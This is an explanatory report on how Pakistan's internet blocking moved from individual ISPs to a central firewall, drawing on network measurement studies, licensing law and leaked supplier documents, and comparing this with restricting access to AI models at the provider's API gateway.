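# Central filtering and provider-by-provider blocking in Pakistan, and what the comparison implies for restricting access to AI models

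## Where a request can be stopped between a user and an online service

The Pakistani state blocks residents' access to websites and online services that it considers blasphemous, indecent or a threat to national security. Until 2013, Internet service providers (ISPs) did most of the blocking, each on its own equipment. That year the state began moving the blocking to a central point that carried most of the country's foreign traffic. Nabi (2013) recorded the change by chance while testing blocked sites from networks in Lahore and Islamabad for *The Anatomy of Web Censorship in Pakistan*. A national firewall, the Web Monitoring System, has since taken over the central blocking. *Pakistan* (Amnesty International, 2025) traced the technology behind the state's surveillance and censorship to companies in Europe, North America, China and the United Arab Emirates.

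People mostly use advanced AI models over the Internet, on computers that the provider runs. A government that wants to restrict access can therefore try to stop requests on their way to the provider, or make the provider refuse them. How well either works depends on how much of the traffic passes through the point where requests are stopped, and on what the operator there can recognise.

### A phone in Lahore opens a website

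Phones are the usual way to get online in Pakistan, where about 163 million of the roughly 168 million broadband subscriptions in October 2026 were mobile. Suppose a phone user in Lahore types in the name of a news site hosted abroad.

The phone first needs the IP address of the site's server, a number such as 192.0.2.1 that identifies a device on the Internet. To get it, the phone sends the site's name to a Domain Name System (DNS) server, usually one that the ISP runs. DNS is the directory that matches names to IP addresses. The ISP can set its server to withhold the address. Equipment further along the path can also reply in the server's place with a false message that no such site exists. This is called DNS injection, and it works even on users who have switched to a foreign DNS server, provided the query is unencrypted. Both methods block the whole site, because the lookup contains only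 the site's name and not the page the user wants.

Once the phone has the IP address, it sends its request in small packets. Each packet has a header with the sender's and recipient's addresses, and a payload with the content. All the packets cross the network of the ISP, here a mobile operator. The simplest block is to drop every packet addressed to a listed IP address, but many sites can share one address. *Digital Filters Explained* (Malik, 2024) cites a count by the network company Cloudflare of 255 million domain names on 10.7 million addresses, or about 24 names per address. Pakistan's 2012 ban on YouTube also disrupted Google Maps, Drive and Analytics because, as Nabi explains, Google ran all of them on the same addresses. Such damage to lawful or untargeted use is usually called overblocking.

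Deep packet inspection is a finer tool. The equipment reads more of a packet than its address in order to classify, log or block it. Plain HTTP, the protocol by which browsers request pages and servers return them, sends everything in readable form, so a filter can block one video and let the rest of the site through. HTTPS, the encrypted version, hides the particular page and its contents, though the site's name usually stays readable while the connection opens. By January 2024 more than 94 per cent of pages in Google's Chrome browser loaded over HTTPS, according to Google figures that Malik quotes. An official who objects to one video on an HTTPS site can block the whole site, leave the video up, or ask the site's owner to remove it. Pakistan faced the same choice in 2006 because the authorities had no equipment that could single out one blog on the Blogspot platform. They blocked all of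 Blogspot for two months.

From the ISP the packets pass to a larger network. In Pakistan this was usually the Pakistan Internet Exchange, run by the state-linked Pakistan Telecommunication Company Limited (PTCL), successor to the old state telephone corporation. In 2004, 98 per cent of ISPs used it to reach the rest of the world. Reporters Without Borders, in *Enemies of the Internet 2014*, described the exchange as the backbone over which most traffic reached the country, and put PTCL's share of national broadband capacity at about 60 per cent. This made it a chokepoint, a place that so much traffic must pass through that a rule applied there reaches most users. In most countries, an Internet exchange is instead a neutral facility where networks swap local traffic, so that a message between two ISPs in the same city need not travel abroad. A filter there would miss most requests for foreign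 sites.

The next point is the international gateway, where traffic leaves the country. In Pakistan, these gateways are mostly the landing stations of submarine cables. PTCL's cables now account for about 59 per cent of the international cable capacity in use, Transworld's for 34 per cent and Cybernet's for 6 per cent. If traffic is proportional to capacity, filters at PTCL's stations alone would miss about two-fifths of it. Mistakes at this level can also affect other countries. In 2008, a botched attempt to block YouTube corrupted the messages that networks use to announce routes to one another, and much of the world could not reach the site for two hours.

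Many requests never reach the gateway. A content delivery network keeps copies of popular material on servers close to users. Doug Madory, an analyst at the network-monitoring company Kentik, told Malik that Facebook, YouTube and Netflix keep such copies inside Pakistani ISPs, and that the delivery networks Akamai and Cloudflare have a presence in the country. A video served from inside the ISP does not cross the border, so a filter there cannot catch it, though it may still catch the phone's first contact with the main site. To block what the filter misses, the state has to go to the ISP or to the company that owns the copies. Aftab Siddiqui of the non-profit Internet Society said that Cloudflare, Akamai and the big social media companies do block content at Pakistan's request, but that the extent is debatable.

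The last place a request can be stopped is the cloud host, the company that rents computers to the website's owner. The host can take the site down. Either the host or the owner can also refuse visitors who appear to be in Pakistan, which is called geoblocking.

### A program calls an AI model

Now suppose a software firm in Lahore has written a program that sends customers' letters to an AI model abroad for translation. The program uses the provider's API, the channel through which software sends requests to a model. Each request includes an API key, a secret string that the provider issued to the firm's account.

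The route begins the same way, with a DNS lookup, the ISP, a larger carrier and the gateway. Because the request travels over HTTPS, a filter in Pakistan can detect the name of the provider's server but not the key, the letter or the choice of model, so it can only block the provider for everyone or for no one. The filter is less likely to miss this request than one for a popular video, because a model composes each answer afresh and a stored copy is of little use. Madory also noted that the big public clouds of Amazon, Microsoft and Google have no data centres in Pakistan, so a request to a model on one of those clouds has to cross the border.

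The API gateway is the entry point at the far end of the route, where the provider or its cloud company decrypts the request and checks the account behind it before the model answers. Nobody else on the route can normally link a request to a customer account. If the provider cancels a customer's key, the key stops working through any ISP and from any country.

None of these points matters once a user has a copy of the model. An open-weight model is one whose files anyone can download and run without the developer's involvement. After the firm has copied the files to its own machine, the letters never leave the building, so a filter could only have stopped the download.

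### How the regulator makes network companies obey

Blocking orders in Pakistan come from the regulator, the Pakistan Telecommunication Authority (PTA). Section 37 of the Prevention of Electronic Crimes Act, 2016 empowers it to block online information when it considers this necessary for the glory of Islam, the security or defence of the country, public order, decency or morality, or in relation to contempt of court or offences under that Act. The PTA was ordering blocks before the Act, and in 2010 it sent all ISPs a list of 597 addresses to block, which Nabi later used for the tests. According to Reporters Without Borders, orders in 2014 normally went from the government to a committee of officials and unnamed security staff, then to the information technology ministry, the PTA and finally the ISPs, though some skipped the committee.

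Courts have ruled against the PTA at least once. In a September 2019 case over the Awami Workers Party's blocked website, the Islamabad High Court ruled that the PTA had violated due process and could not block a site without written notice, according to Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2020* (2020). The PTA has little independence from the federal government, which appoints its members. The National Assembly has passed a bill, the *Pakistan Telecommunication (Re-organization) (Amendment) Act, 2026*, that would let the Prime Minister appoint them instead.

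ISPs obey the PTA because they need a licence. Under the *Pakistan Telecommunication (Re-Organization) Act, 1996*, in the PTA's 2026 text, almost nobody may run a network or sell a telecommunication service without one. The current ISP licence, the PTA's *Class License for Provision of Internet Services* (2025), requires the holder to follow all PTA orders and to block websites, web content "or other services as and when directed by the Authority". The PTA's template for mobile licences, *License Template Annex 'F' of the IM* (2026), which covers the phone in Lahore, contains the same clause. Samaa TV's *PTA finalises draft for fixed satellite services licence* reports a similar duty in the draft licence for satellite services. The phrase "other services" is broad enough to include an AI service.

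An ISP that disobeys gets a notice and has thirty days to explain itself. After that, the 1996 Act lets the PTA fine it up to 350 million rupees, more than a thousand times the 300,000 rupees a new ISP pays for a licence covering one district. If the breach is grave or persistent, the PTA can also suspend or end the licence or appoint an administrator to run the company. Under the ISP licence, the penalties also include a public apology in a newspaper on two consecutive days. To help the PTA check compliance, the licence allows inspectors to visit at any time and requires the ISP to keep a year of session logs. However, it requires ISPs to block web content only "on best effort basis".

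The licences also help to create the chokepoint. An ISP must buy its bandwidth from PTCL or another licensed carrier, and may not connect its system to a provider abroad. Traffic from more than 200 ISPs must therefore pass through a much smaller number of carriers. The PTA's *Long Distance International (LDI) License* (2025) requires international carriers to pay for and maintain systems that include "web content filtering", at premises the PTA chooses, and to give the PTA access to them. So central filtering depends on threats to companies' licences, just as ISP blocking does, but the state has far fewer companies to threaten.

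In November 2025 the PTA extended licensing to virtual private networks (VPNs), as The News reported in *PTA begins licencing VPN service providers* (2025). A VPN encrypts a user's traffic and sends it through a computer elsewhere before it reaches its destination, so a filter between the user and that computer can read only the VPN's address. Licensing gives the regulator leverage over VPN companies that want to operate legally in Pakistan, but not over a foreign website or AI company that holds no Pakistani licence. For social media, the National Assembly's *Prevention of Electronic Crimes (Amendment) Act, 2025* (2025) instead provides for a separate authority and a Social Media Protection Tribunal.

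### Inbound and outbound restriction

Pakistan uses filtering to limit which services its residents can reach, which is an inbound restriction. American limits on AI exports are outbound, since they restrict which customers American companies may serve.

Pakistan can give orders to the networks near the user, such as a mobile operator in Lahore, and the United States can give orders to an AI provider in California, but neither can give orders to the other's companies. The Pakistani operator must verify a customer's identity before activating a SIM card, so it has a good idea who is connected, but encryption hides what that customer sends. The AI provider can read what it receives but may have only a weak idea of who sent it. A VPN makes both kinds of restriction harder to enforce because it hides the destination from the operator and the origin from the provider.

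### A simple measure of coverage

Coverage is the share of the targeted use that a restriction actually stops. When each ISP does its own blocking, coverage is the sum, over all ISPs, of market share times compliance:

coverage = (share of ISP 1 × compliance of ISP 1) + (share of ISP 2 × compliance of ISP 2) + …

"Market share" here means the ISP's share of the use that the state wants to stop, which may differ from its share of subscribers. "Compliance" means the fraction of that use the ISP stops in practice, whether it misses the rest through reluctance or through poor equipment. Take three ISPs, with numbers invented for the purpose:

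| ISP | Share of targeted use | Compliance | Contribution to coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 90% | 45% |
| B | 30% | 80% | 24% |
| C | 20% | 40% | 8% |
| All | 100% | | 77% |

Under central filtering there are only two numbers:

coverage = share of targeted traffic that crosses equipped points × accuracy of the filter

Accuracy is the share of targeted requests crossing those points that the filter recognises and blocks. If 95 per cent of the targeted traffic crosses an equipped point and the filter catches 90 per cent of that (these figures are also invented), coverage is 85.5 per cent. This is higher than under provider-by-provider blocking, mainly because ISP C's customers no longer benefit from its lax enforcement.

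If much of the targeted material sat on delivery servers inside the ISPs, so that only 75 per cent of the traffic crossed an equipped point, the same filter's coverage would fall to 67.5 per cent, below the 77 per cent achieved by the separate ISP blocks. If 95 per cent of the traffic still crossed an equipped point but encryption cut the filter's accuracy to 75 per cent, coverage would be about 71 per cent, also below the ISPs' figure. With the filter at 90 per cent accuracy, the central system needs about 86 per cent of the traffic to cross its equipment before it beats these three ISPs. PTCL's cables have 59 per cent of capacity, so even a perfect filter on them alone would fall well short of 77 per cent, again assuming that traffic follows capacity.

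A state can use both systems at once, and Reporters Without Borders found blocking at both the exchange and the ISPs in 2014. If the two invented systems' misses were unrelated, running both would cover nearly 97 per cent of the targeted use, because the ISPs would miss 23 per cent of the 14.5 per cent that the central system missed. In practice the misses overlap, since a site missing from the PTA's list gets past both filters, and so does a user with a working VPN. If a fifth of the targeted use moves to VPNs that neither system can detect, the ISPs' coverage falls from 77 per cent to about 62 and the central system's from 85.5 per cent to about 68, so the central system still covers more.

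Coverage does not show how a blocking system fails or how much it overblocks. A fault at ISP C lowers coverage by 8 points, while a fault that shuts down the central filter removes all coverage at once. A state that cut every cable would score close to 100 per cent against foreign services, so any coverage figure needs a second figure for the lawful use that was blocked along with the target.

The same arithmetic applies at an AI provider's gateway, with the provider's account checks in place of the filter. The result depends on what counts as targeted use. If the target is direct connections from a given country to the provider, all of them reach the gateway. If the target is any use of the model by people in that country, the total also includes requests sent through someone else's account and, for an open-weight model, use of copies running on machines that never contact the provider.

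## Network tests of the 2013 shift

The evidence that Pakistan began to filter centrally in 2013 comes mainly from researchers who requested banned pages from inside the country and recorded what came back. Each test shows what happened to a request on one network on one day, but seldom where along the route the request was blocked. Most of the doubt about how far Pakistan had centralised its filtering by 2017 comes from not knowing that location.

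### The plan of 2012

The year before, on 22 February 2012, the National ICT R&D Fund, a division of the information technology ministry, placed a notice in local papers asking for proposals for a national filter, according to The Express Tribune's *Government may set up national internet blocking system* (2012). About 50 ISPs were then blocking sites on the PTA's instructions. The Fund's request, *National URL Filtering and Blocking System* (2012), described this work as manual and said the companies had "expressed their inability to block millions of undesirable web sites". Wahajus Siraj, who headed the ISPs' association and sat on the Fund's board, supported the plan. He argued that the ISPs had neither the time nor the money to take the sites down, according to Brummitt's *Wanted* (2012).

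At the time, two companies, PTCL and Transworld, brought in the country's Internet traffic, which was about 85 gigabits per second at the end of 2011. The Fund wanted filtering boxes at both companies' distribution points in Karachi, Lahore and Islamabad. A small central team would manage one database of banned URLs (the full addresses of web pages), and every box would load an updated copy each day. Each box had to handle at least 10 gigabits per second, hold up to 50 million URLs and add no more than one millisecond of delay. It also had to block anything from a whole domain to a single file.

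Nine such boxes could have carried the traffic of 2011, but traffic was growing by 40 to 50 per cent a year, so the Fund asked for a design that could expand by stacking more of them. If a box failed, traffic was to bypass it automatically, which would have let banned pages through without cutting anybody off.

The plan called for one central list and one team, but the filtering would happen in many boxes at two companies, PTCL and Transworld. Judged against this plan, the shift would be complete once boxes at both companies were enforcing the whole list and the ISPs no longer had to block anything themselves.

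### Nabi's list, networks and script

Nabi started from the PTA's 2010 list of 597 addresses, much of which was out of date. Dozens of entries were individual YouTube videos. Because the state had blocked all of YouTube in September 2012, he replaced them with a single entry for the site, which left 562. He then removed duplicates, which left 429, and sites that had gone offline, most of them web proxies, which left 307. He loaded all 307 through a VPN that ended in the United States, which confirmed that the sites were still running but did not test whether Pakistan was still blocking them.

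He ran the tests from five networks: two universities and a home in Lahore, and a home and a mobile connection in Islamabad. One university had lines from three ISPs and the other from two, with automatic switching if a line failed. Each home used a single, different ISP. He tested at night, repeated the tests on separate occasions and reported only results that were free of ordinary connection errors.

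For each site his script took four steps:

1. It looked up the site's IP address, using the ISP's own DNS server and five public ones, including Google's. If the lookup failed, the script marked the site as blocked.
2. It tried to open a connection to that IP address on port 80, which web servers use for unencrypted HTTP. A failure here would suggest that somebody was dropping all traffic to the address.
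3. It added the site's address to the end of google.com and requested the result. Google has no such page, so the normal reply is "404 Not Found". Any other reply would suggest a filter that reacts to words in a web address.
4. It requested the page itself and saved the reply, including the destination of any redirect.

| What stopped the site | Before April 2013 | After April 2013 |
|---|---|---|
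| DNS injection | 187 | 179 |
| Block on the IP address | 0 | 0 |
| Keyword in the web address | 0 | 0 |
| Interference with the HTTP reply | 5 | 5 |
| Nothing | 115 | 123 |

In both rounds, DNS injection accounted for about 97 per cent of the blocked sites. Switching to a foreign DNS server did not get around the blocking. Queries to Google and Level3 drew the same false reply as queries to the ISP's own server, while queries to Norton, Comodo and OpenDNS each returned the address of that service's own error page for nonexistent names. Nabi could not work out how the censoring equipment matched each service's responses.

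More than a third of the sites opened normally. Nabi inferred that the authorities had unblocked them since 2010, although an ISP that had stopped enforcing the list would produce the same result. Under the new system, eight fewer sites on the PTA's old list were blocked than before.

### How each system replaced YouTube with a warning

For five sites, including YouTube, the DNS lookup succeeded but the web request was blocked, and the change showed at this second stage. Nabi recorded the packets exchanged during a visit to YouTube under each system.

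Before April, the browser requested the home page from YouTube's IP address. It received a reply with YouTube's address in the sender field and the code "302 Found", which redirected it to a machine at 10.16.6.41. The browser then sent a request to that machine, which returned a warning page with the code "200 OK", meaning success, and YouTube's real reply never reached the user.

Addresses that begin with 10 are reserved for private networks and do not work across the open Internet, so the machine with the warning page was probably inside the ISP's own network. The redirect also contained what looks like the customer's IP address and a label beginning "Isb", presumably for Islamabad. On other networks, Nabi saw the same sequence of packets but different machines and warnings. One ISP told customers to consult the PTA. Another said the block might be due to the PTA or to the ISP's own policy,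 and gave a customer care number. Nabi reasonably concluded that each ISP was doing its own redirecting.

After April the exchange was shorter, with no redirect and no second machine. The browser sent the same request to YouTube, and the reply again had YouTube's address in the sender field. This reply had the code "200 OK" and contained the warning page. The browser treated the warning as YouTube's home page and did not try again to load the real one. It then requested only the small icon that browsers display beside a page's title, from the same address. The real connection to YouTube eventually timed out. The new warning page was headed "Surf Safely!" and did not name an ISP.

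Both systems blocked HTTP requests based on the site name and page path they contained. Nabi tested this by forging these fields in requests to a site that nobody was blocking. When the site name was youtube.com, the warning appeared regardless of where the request was going. When it was vimeo.com, the request went through unless the path was the number of one particular video. Both systems could therefore block a single video on an unencrypted site.

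Nabi noticed the new page in May 2013. A field in the reply showed that the page was last modified on 19 April, and he suspected that the new system started that day. The field records only when someone last saved the file, so the start date is only a good guess.

### What the before-and-after comparison supports

Four of the five networks displayed the new page. The fifth, the home network in Islamabad, still had the old redirect. Nabi concluded that the country was moving in phases from filtering at the ISPs to filtering at the Internet exchange.

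The web filter changed for all the blocked sites, not just these five. In a follow-up, Nabi obtained the true IP addresses of the DNS-blocked sites from an online lookup service and requested the pages directly. All of them were also blocked over HTTP, with the redirect under the old system and the false "200 OK" under the new one. DNS injection was an extra layer in front of the same web filter.

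DNS blocking worked the same way before and after April, so it gives no sign of a shift that month. Nabi's data are compatible with either ISPs or a central device sending the false DNS replies. If ISPs sent them, ISPs were still stopping most requests after the supposed shift. If a central device sent them, some central blocking predated the new system.

His choice of networks is a more serious limitation than the number of sites. He writes that he used the mobile network only for the tests after April, yet he also reports seeing the old redirects on "all 5 networks". If he added the mobile network only after April, it has no baseline, and the comparison is between three networks that changed and one that did not. Two of the three that changed were university networks that used several ISPs, so readers cannot tell which ISP carried a given test.

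A shared page may not mean shared equipment, because a regulator could send every ISP the same page to install. The false reply carried YouTube's address, so the trace does not show which machine produced it. Researchers can locate a filter by sending the same request repeatedly with a hop limit, the number of routers a packet may cross before one discards it, and raising the limit by one each time. The warning first appears when the request reaches the filter. Nabi reports no such test.

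Still, both the block page and the method of delivering it changed on several networks between two rounds of tests. One new device upstream of those networks would explain this more easily than several companies rebuilding their filters to the same design at about the same time. The tests are good evidence of a common filter upstream of the networks that Nabi used, but much weaker evidence of one upstream of other networks.

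### Netsweeper on PTCL's network

Researchers at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab found a candidate for that common filter almost immediately. On 2 May 2013, Twitter users reported that the blogging site Tumblr was blocked in parts of Pakistan. The researchers knew that filters made by Netsweeper, a Canadian company, had blocked Tumblr in several Gulf countries and Yemen after misclassifying it as pornography. They searched Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, and found a Netsweeper installation on PTCL's network, and a second in June. An older scan suggested that the second device had been online but not yet configured in December 2012, which would fit a launch the following spring.

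Citizen Lab published the findings in June as *O Pakistan, We Stand on Guard for Thee* (2013). Testers on PTCL connections in several parts of the country requested 1,465 URLs, and a computer in Toronto requested the same ones for comparison. They found 123 blocked. For 51 of these, the testers at least sometimes got a warning page that loaded from the Netsweeper device. Another 39 led to a different warning page, 31 failed at the DNS lookup or resolved to the user's own machine, and two had the connection ignored or cut off. Some pages opened in one test but not in another. Even on the network where Netsweeper was certainly running, it accounted for less than half of the blocked URLs.

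Citizen Lab's report is inconsistent about whether this was an ISP's filter or a national one. The technical analysis describes censorship "on an ISP-wide level", but the conclusion places the equipment at the level of the national Internet exchange. PTCL ran both the exchange and the country's largest ISP, and every test used a PTCL connection, so the results cannot show which description is right. The code of the Netsweeper page assigns the user to a group called "PTCL2", under a username ending in "WLL", the usual abbreviation for wireless local loop, a retail telephone and Internet service. This is slight evidence that the device was applying a policy to PTCL's own subscribers. It may have been filtering other ISPs' traffic too, but the tests could not have detected that.

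The researchers also collected warning pages from five other ISPs, including Transworld. These pages did not come from Netsweeper installations, but their wording was so close to PTCL's that Citizen Lab inferred a uniform requirement for the text. This weakens the argument based on Nabi's shared page, since similar pages could evidently appear without shared equipment. A uniform text requirement does not explain why the method of blocking also changed.

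Neither study connects Netsweeper to the 2012 request for proposals. The Fund had asked for a system developed within Pakistan and installed at both PTCL and Transworld, but Citizen Lab found a Canadian product at PTCL.

Canada could in principle have restricted such sales from its end. The Pakistani group Bolo Bhi asked the Canadian High Commission in July 2013 to help get answers from the company. According to Citizen Lab's *Netsweeper in Pakistan* (2013), the High Commissioner replied that Canadian firms abroad were expected to obey both local and Canadian law, and that Pakistan's government was responsible for managing information technology.

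### Later tests from 2013 to 2017

If a central filter had replaced the ISPs' own filters, a banned site should have failed in much the same way on every network. YouTube is the best test case because the state kept it blocked until January 2016 and several groups of researchers tested the block.

For *Monitoring Internet Censorship with UBICA*, Aceto, Botta and colleagues ran tests from volunteers' computers and home routers over four months in the winter of 2013–14. Their software compared the size of each page in Pakistan with its size elsewhere, because a warning page is usually much shorter than the page it replaces. One proxy site's page was 14,753 bytes in the United States but 343 bytes in Pakistan. The researchers opened the shorter version and found that it redirected to a warning page.

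YouTube was unreachable on all five Pakistani networks in the comparison, but for different reasons. On Micronet and Wi-Tribe, a false DNS reply sent the browser to a warning page. On PTCL, the false reply was 127.0.0.1, the address a computer uses for itself, so the browser looked for YouTube on the user's own machine and the user got no explanation. On Transworld and a network registered as National WiMAX, the DNS lookup worked, but something further along tampered with the web page. Nabi had found YouTube blocked only at the HTTP stage, so the false DNS replies on three of these networks differed from his findings.

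*Analyzing Internet Censorship in Pakistan* (2016), co-written by Tahir Ahmad of the same team, reported a similar division among a partly different set of five ISPs. Wi-Tribe, PTCL and Nayatel tampered with DNS, while Wateen and Qubee tampered with HTTP. Lantern's summary of a traffic study by Khattak and colleagues describes another method at one ISP, where forged messages were resetting the connections for most YouTube requests by August 2013.

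From February to September 2015, two years after the supposed shift, Nisar, Kashaf and colleagues tested two of the country's largest ISPs, which they call ISP-A and ISP-B (*A Case for Marrying Censorship Measurements with Circumvention*, 2015). They worked from a campus in Lahore with lines from both ISPs and from homes in Karachi on ISP-B. ISP-A redirected HTTP requests for YouTube to a warning page, much as Nabi's networks had before April 2013, but the HTTPS version worked. ISP-B gave a false DNS reply for YouTube and also dropped both HTTP and HTTPS requests. For other banned sites, ISP-B returned a warning page inside a frame, and some of those sites opened over HTTPS.

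| When | Network | What happened to a request for YouTube |
|---|---|---|
| May 2013 | Four of Nabi's five networks | False "200 OK" reply containing a common warning page |
| May 2013 | Home in Islamabad | Redirect to the ISP's own warning page |
| Winter 2013–14 | Micronet, Wi-Tribe | False DNS reply leading to a warning page |
| Winter 2013–14 | PTCL | False DNS reply pointing to the user's own machine |
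| Winter 2013–14 | Transworld, National WiMAX | Correct DNS reply, then a different page |
| 2015 | ISP-A | Redirect to a warning page over HTTP; HTTPS worked |
| 2015 | ISP-B | False DNS reply; HTTP and HTTPS requests dropped |

The researchers attributed the differences to how much each ISP could spend on equipment and staff, and to the practice of spreading the load over several filters. They also showed that users could exploit these differences by relaying traffic through a customer of a less thorough Pakistani ISP, without needing a relay abroad. A computer on ISP-B that sent its YouTube traffic through one on ISP-A usually loaded the page faster than it did with Tor, an anonymity network that relays traffic through several machines.

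*Internet Censorship in Pakistan* (2017) reports the longest series of tests, which ran from October 2014 to September 2017. The Open Observatory of Network Interference (OONI), which collects measurements from volunteers, ran the tests with the Pakistani group Bytes for All and published the report. Volunteers on 22 networks tested 950 URLs chosen for Pakistan and 1,107 of international interest, and confirmed that 210 were blocked. OONI reported that ISPs were blocking only the unencrypted versions of sites, although its table of blocked pages includes one HTTPS address. The ISPs could previously block individual pages on Wikipedia, Twitter and YouTube, but lost that ability as those sites moved to HTTPS.

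The study covered 22 networks, but nearly all the measurements came from one, so it provides little evidence of how ISPs differed. Volunteers on that network received two different warning pages, sometimes for the same URL. OONI labels one page "micronet", the name of an ISP whose warning Citizen Lab had collected in 2013. It labels the other "surf-safe", which seems to refer to the page headed "Surf Safely!" that Nabi had found on four networks. The surf-safe page also appeared on a second network. If the labels mean what they seem to, some customers were behind both an ISP's filter and a common one. One page could also have replaced the other during the three years, since OONI's tables do not give a date for each block.

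A block that the state imposed at short notice was uneven in the same way. During protests in Islamabad in November 2017, Twitter and Instagram became unreachable for several days. *Incentivizing Censorship Measurements via Circumvention*, by Nisar, Kashaf and colleagues, describes a tool that recorded and evaded blocks, which some Pakistani users were running at the time. At 13:31 on 25 November, a request for Twitter on one network timed out. A minute later, a request for it on PTCL's network brought up a warning page. The times are those of the users' visits and do not show when each block began, but the two networks were clearly blocking the same site in different ways.

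### How far the shift had gone by 2017

These differences prove that ISPs were still blocking, but they do not rule out a central filter. An ISP's equipment is closer to the user, so its block comes first and hides any block further along the route.

The requests that got through are more informative about the central filter. In 2015, YouTube was the best-known banned site in Pakistan, yet ISP-A's customers could open it over HTTPS. Either their traffic did not pass through a central filter, or the filter could not stop an encrypted connection to YouTube. ISP-B could stop one, so blocking was technically possible. Access to the most prominent site on the PTA's list therefore still depended on a person's Internet provider.

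The PTA's own conduct also suggests that the national filter was not running across the country. According to OONI, the PTA told ISPs in January 2016, on directions from the Supreme Court, to block about 400,000 websites. The ISPs answered that blocking on this scale would be expensive, and PTCL reported that it had blocked 200,000. Under the 2012 plan, each box in the national filter was supposed to hold 50 million URLs so that ISPs would not have to do this. Had the filter been running nationwide, the PTA could have loaded the list centrally, and the ISPs would have had little reason to raise the cost.

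Most likely, the state added a common filter at PTCL in 2013, which covered PTCL's subscribers and probably those of several other networks, and ISPs kept their own filters in front of it. Reporters Without Borders described blocking at both levels in 2014. Nabi was right that central filtering had begun and was arriving in phases, but by the end of 2017 there was still no sign that it had reached every network. The tests don't show a matching installation at Transworld, the other company in the plan. Nobody measured what share of the country's traffic passed through the common filter, so its coverage in those years is unknown. The first version of the Web Monitoring System followed in 2018.

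## Leaked documents on the national firewall at the international gateways

For the years after 2017, there is better evidence than network tests of where the filtering took place. Commercial trade-shipment databases show which companies sent filtering equipment to Pakistan, and documents leaked from one supplier identify the buildings that housed it. Amnesty International's *Shadows of Control* (2025) combines these sources. Amnesty calls the first Web Monitoring System, from 2018, WMS 1.0 and its 2023 replacement WMS 2.0.

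### The Sandvine system

The PTA issued its first tender for the system in 2018. It wanted software that would crawl the web, find "immoral" pages by their keywords and block them. According to Amnesty International, the technology was not yet good enough to find pages this way, but the blocking worked.

The filtering equipment came from Sandvine, a Canadian company that specialised in deep packet inspection. The news site Coda Story obtained a copy of the contract, and Naya Daur's *Who Are The Companies Working With Pakistani Authorities On Web Monitoring* (2019) relays the details. The $18.5 million contract was dated 12 December 2018, and its parties included PTCL and Inbox Business Technologies, Sandvine's local partner. The system was to "measure and record traffic and call data" for the PTA.

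The contract was dated mid-December, so the system was probably not running across the country in 2018, and a Dawn report puts the first installation in 2019. Amnesty International found Sandvine's name in trade data from 2017, although Profit's *Global tech firms enabled Pakistan's mass surveillance and censorship infrastructure; Amnesty report* (2025) dates the first shipments to 2016. The equipment went to Inbox and two other companies with a history of government work, SN Skies and A Hamson. ISPs also buy Sandvine's products for ordinary traffic management, so the trade records alone cannot show which boxes ended up in the national firewall.

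### The leak from Geedge Networks

The evidence on WMS 2.0 is much more detailed because files from its main supplier, the Chinese company Geedge Networks, leaked. Geedge was founded in 2018. Its chief scientist is Fang Binxing, known as the father of the Great Firewall, China's national censorship system. *Geedge & MESA Leak* (Wu, 2025) reports that many of the company's engineers came from MESA Lab, a research group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

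A group of journalists and researchers spent almost a year studying more than 100,000 internal documents that leaked in 2024, according to Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025). On 11 September 2025, about 600 gigabytes of files became public. Roughly four-fifths was a single archive of software packages, and the rest included manuals, engineers' work tickets and source code. The research group InterSecLab reported in *The Internet Coup* (2025) that Geedge had contracts with the governments of Pakistan, Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Myanmar and a fifth country it could not identify.

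Independent evidence supports the authenticity of the leaked documents. Trade records show that ELINC China, a subsidiary of the state-owned China Electronics Corporation, shipped a particular model of server to a Pakistani firm, ELC Solutions. Amnesty found similar-looking servers in screenshots from Pakistan.

Ablove, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Analysis of the Geedge Networks Firewall Source Code Leak*, built and ran a copy of Geedge's main product, the Tiangou Secure Gateway, from the leaked source code. They found quirks in how the program generates random numbers and reads messages, and used these to identify similar equipment in the live Great Firewall. Code that shares such quirks with a working censorship system would be very hard to fake. The match was only partial, since one of the three known DNS injection systems in the Great Firewall behaved like Geedge's code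 and the other two did not, according to Cimpanu (2026) in *Academics find source code overlaps between Geedge and China's Great Firewall*.

### Four sites and one operator

One leaked document describes the state of the Pakistani system on 8 December 2023. Amnesty International found four sites in it:

- an international gateway in Karachi belonging to Zong, a mobile operator, also known as the "VOIP Command Center" (VoIP means phone calls over the Internet)
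- PTCL's Pak Capital telephone exchange
- PTCL's Misri Shah telephone exchange
- the cable landing station of Transworld

Other leaked data show that the PTA runs the equipment. Pakistan's central filter is therefore installed at several points on the premises of three companies but has a single operator.

The earlier tests found signs of a common filter on PTCL's network but none at Transworld, the other big carrier. The leaked documents place equipment at both. The two companies' cables account for about 93 per cent of the international capacity in use today. If traffic is proportional to capacity, and if everything the two companies carried passed through the equipment, then it covered about 93 per cent of foreign traffic. The true share was probably lower, because the list of sites does not show that all of PTCL's routes passed through its two listed exchanges, and videos served from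 inside the ISPs would not have reached any of the four sites.

If the hardware at one of the four sites breaks down, the other three can keep working, but a mistaken rule from the PTA can take effect at all four.

The same document records 650,000 URL entries, more than the 400,000 websites that the PTA told ISPs to block in January 2016 but a small fraction of the 50 million URLs that each box was supposed to hold under the 2012 plan. Dawn's *Pakistani authorities allegedly spying on millions through mass surveillance systems* (2025) cites Amnesty for more than 1.4 million URLs blocked since 2016. That figure is a running total and may include pages that the PTA later unblocked or that ISPs blocked themselves. The New Arab's *Pakistan spying on millions through phone-tapping, firewall, Amnesty says* gives 650,000 as the number of links "currently" blocked in 2025, but this is probably the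 2023 count.

### How the Tiangou Secure Gateway handles a connection

Lantern, which makes a tool for evading censorship, used an AI model to extract findings from the leak and published them as an index. The entries are leads that a human researcher would want to check against the files. One of them, Lantern (2026), draws on an internal troubleshooting manual and a performance-testing document to set out the order in which the gateway works. Take the phone user in Lahore again, who is now trying to open a banned news site hosted abroad:

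1. Hardware from Niagara Networks, an American company, taps the optical fibre and feeds the traffic to Geedge's servers.
2. A program called Marsio takes the packets from the server's network card.
3. The inspection engine, Sapp, groups the packets into flows. A flow is everything that one device and one server exchange over a single connection. Sapp works out which protocol the flow uses and extracts fields that identify it, such as the name of the news site.
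4. A matching program, Maat, compares these fields with the list of rules. A rule can apply to an IP address or a type of application, among other things.
5. The gateway applies the rule. It can treat the flow as a firewall would and block it, or pass it to a proxy, a program that sits in the middle of the connection and can alter what each side receives.

The gateway can also write a log entry for the session, whether or not it blocks anything.

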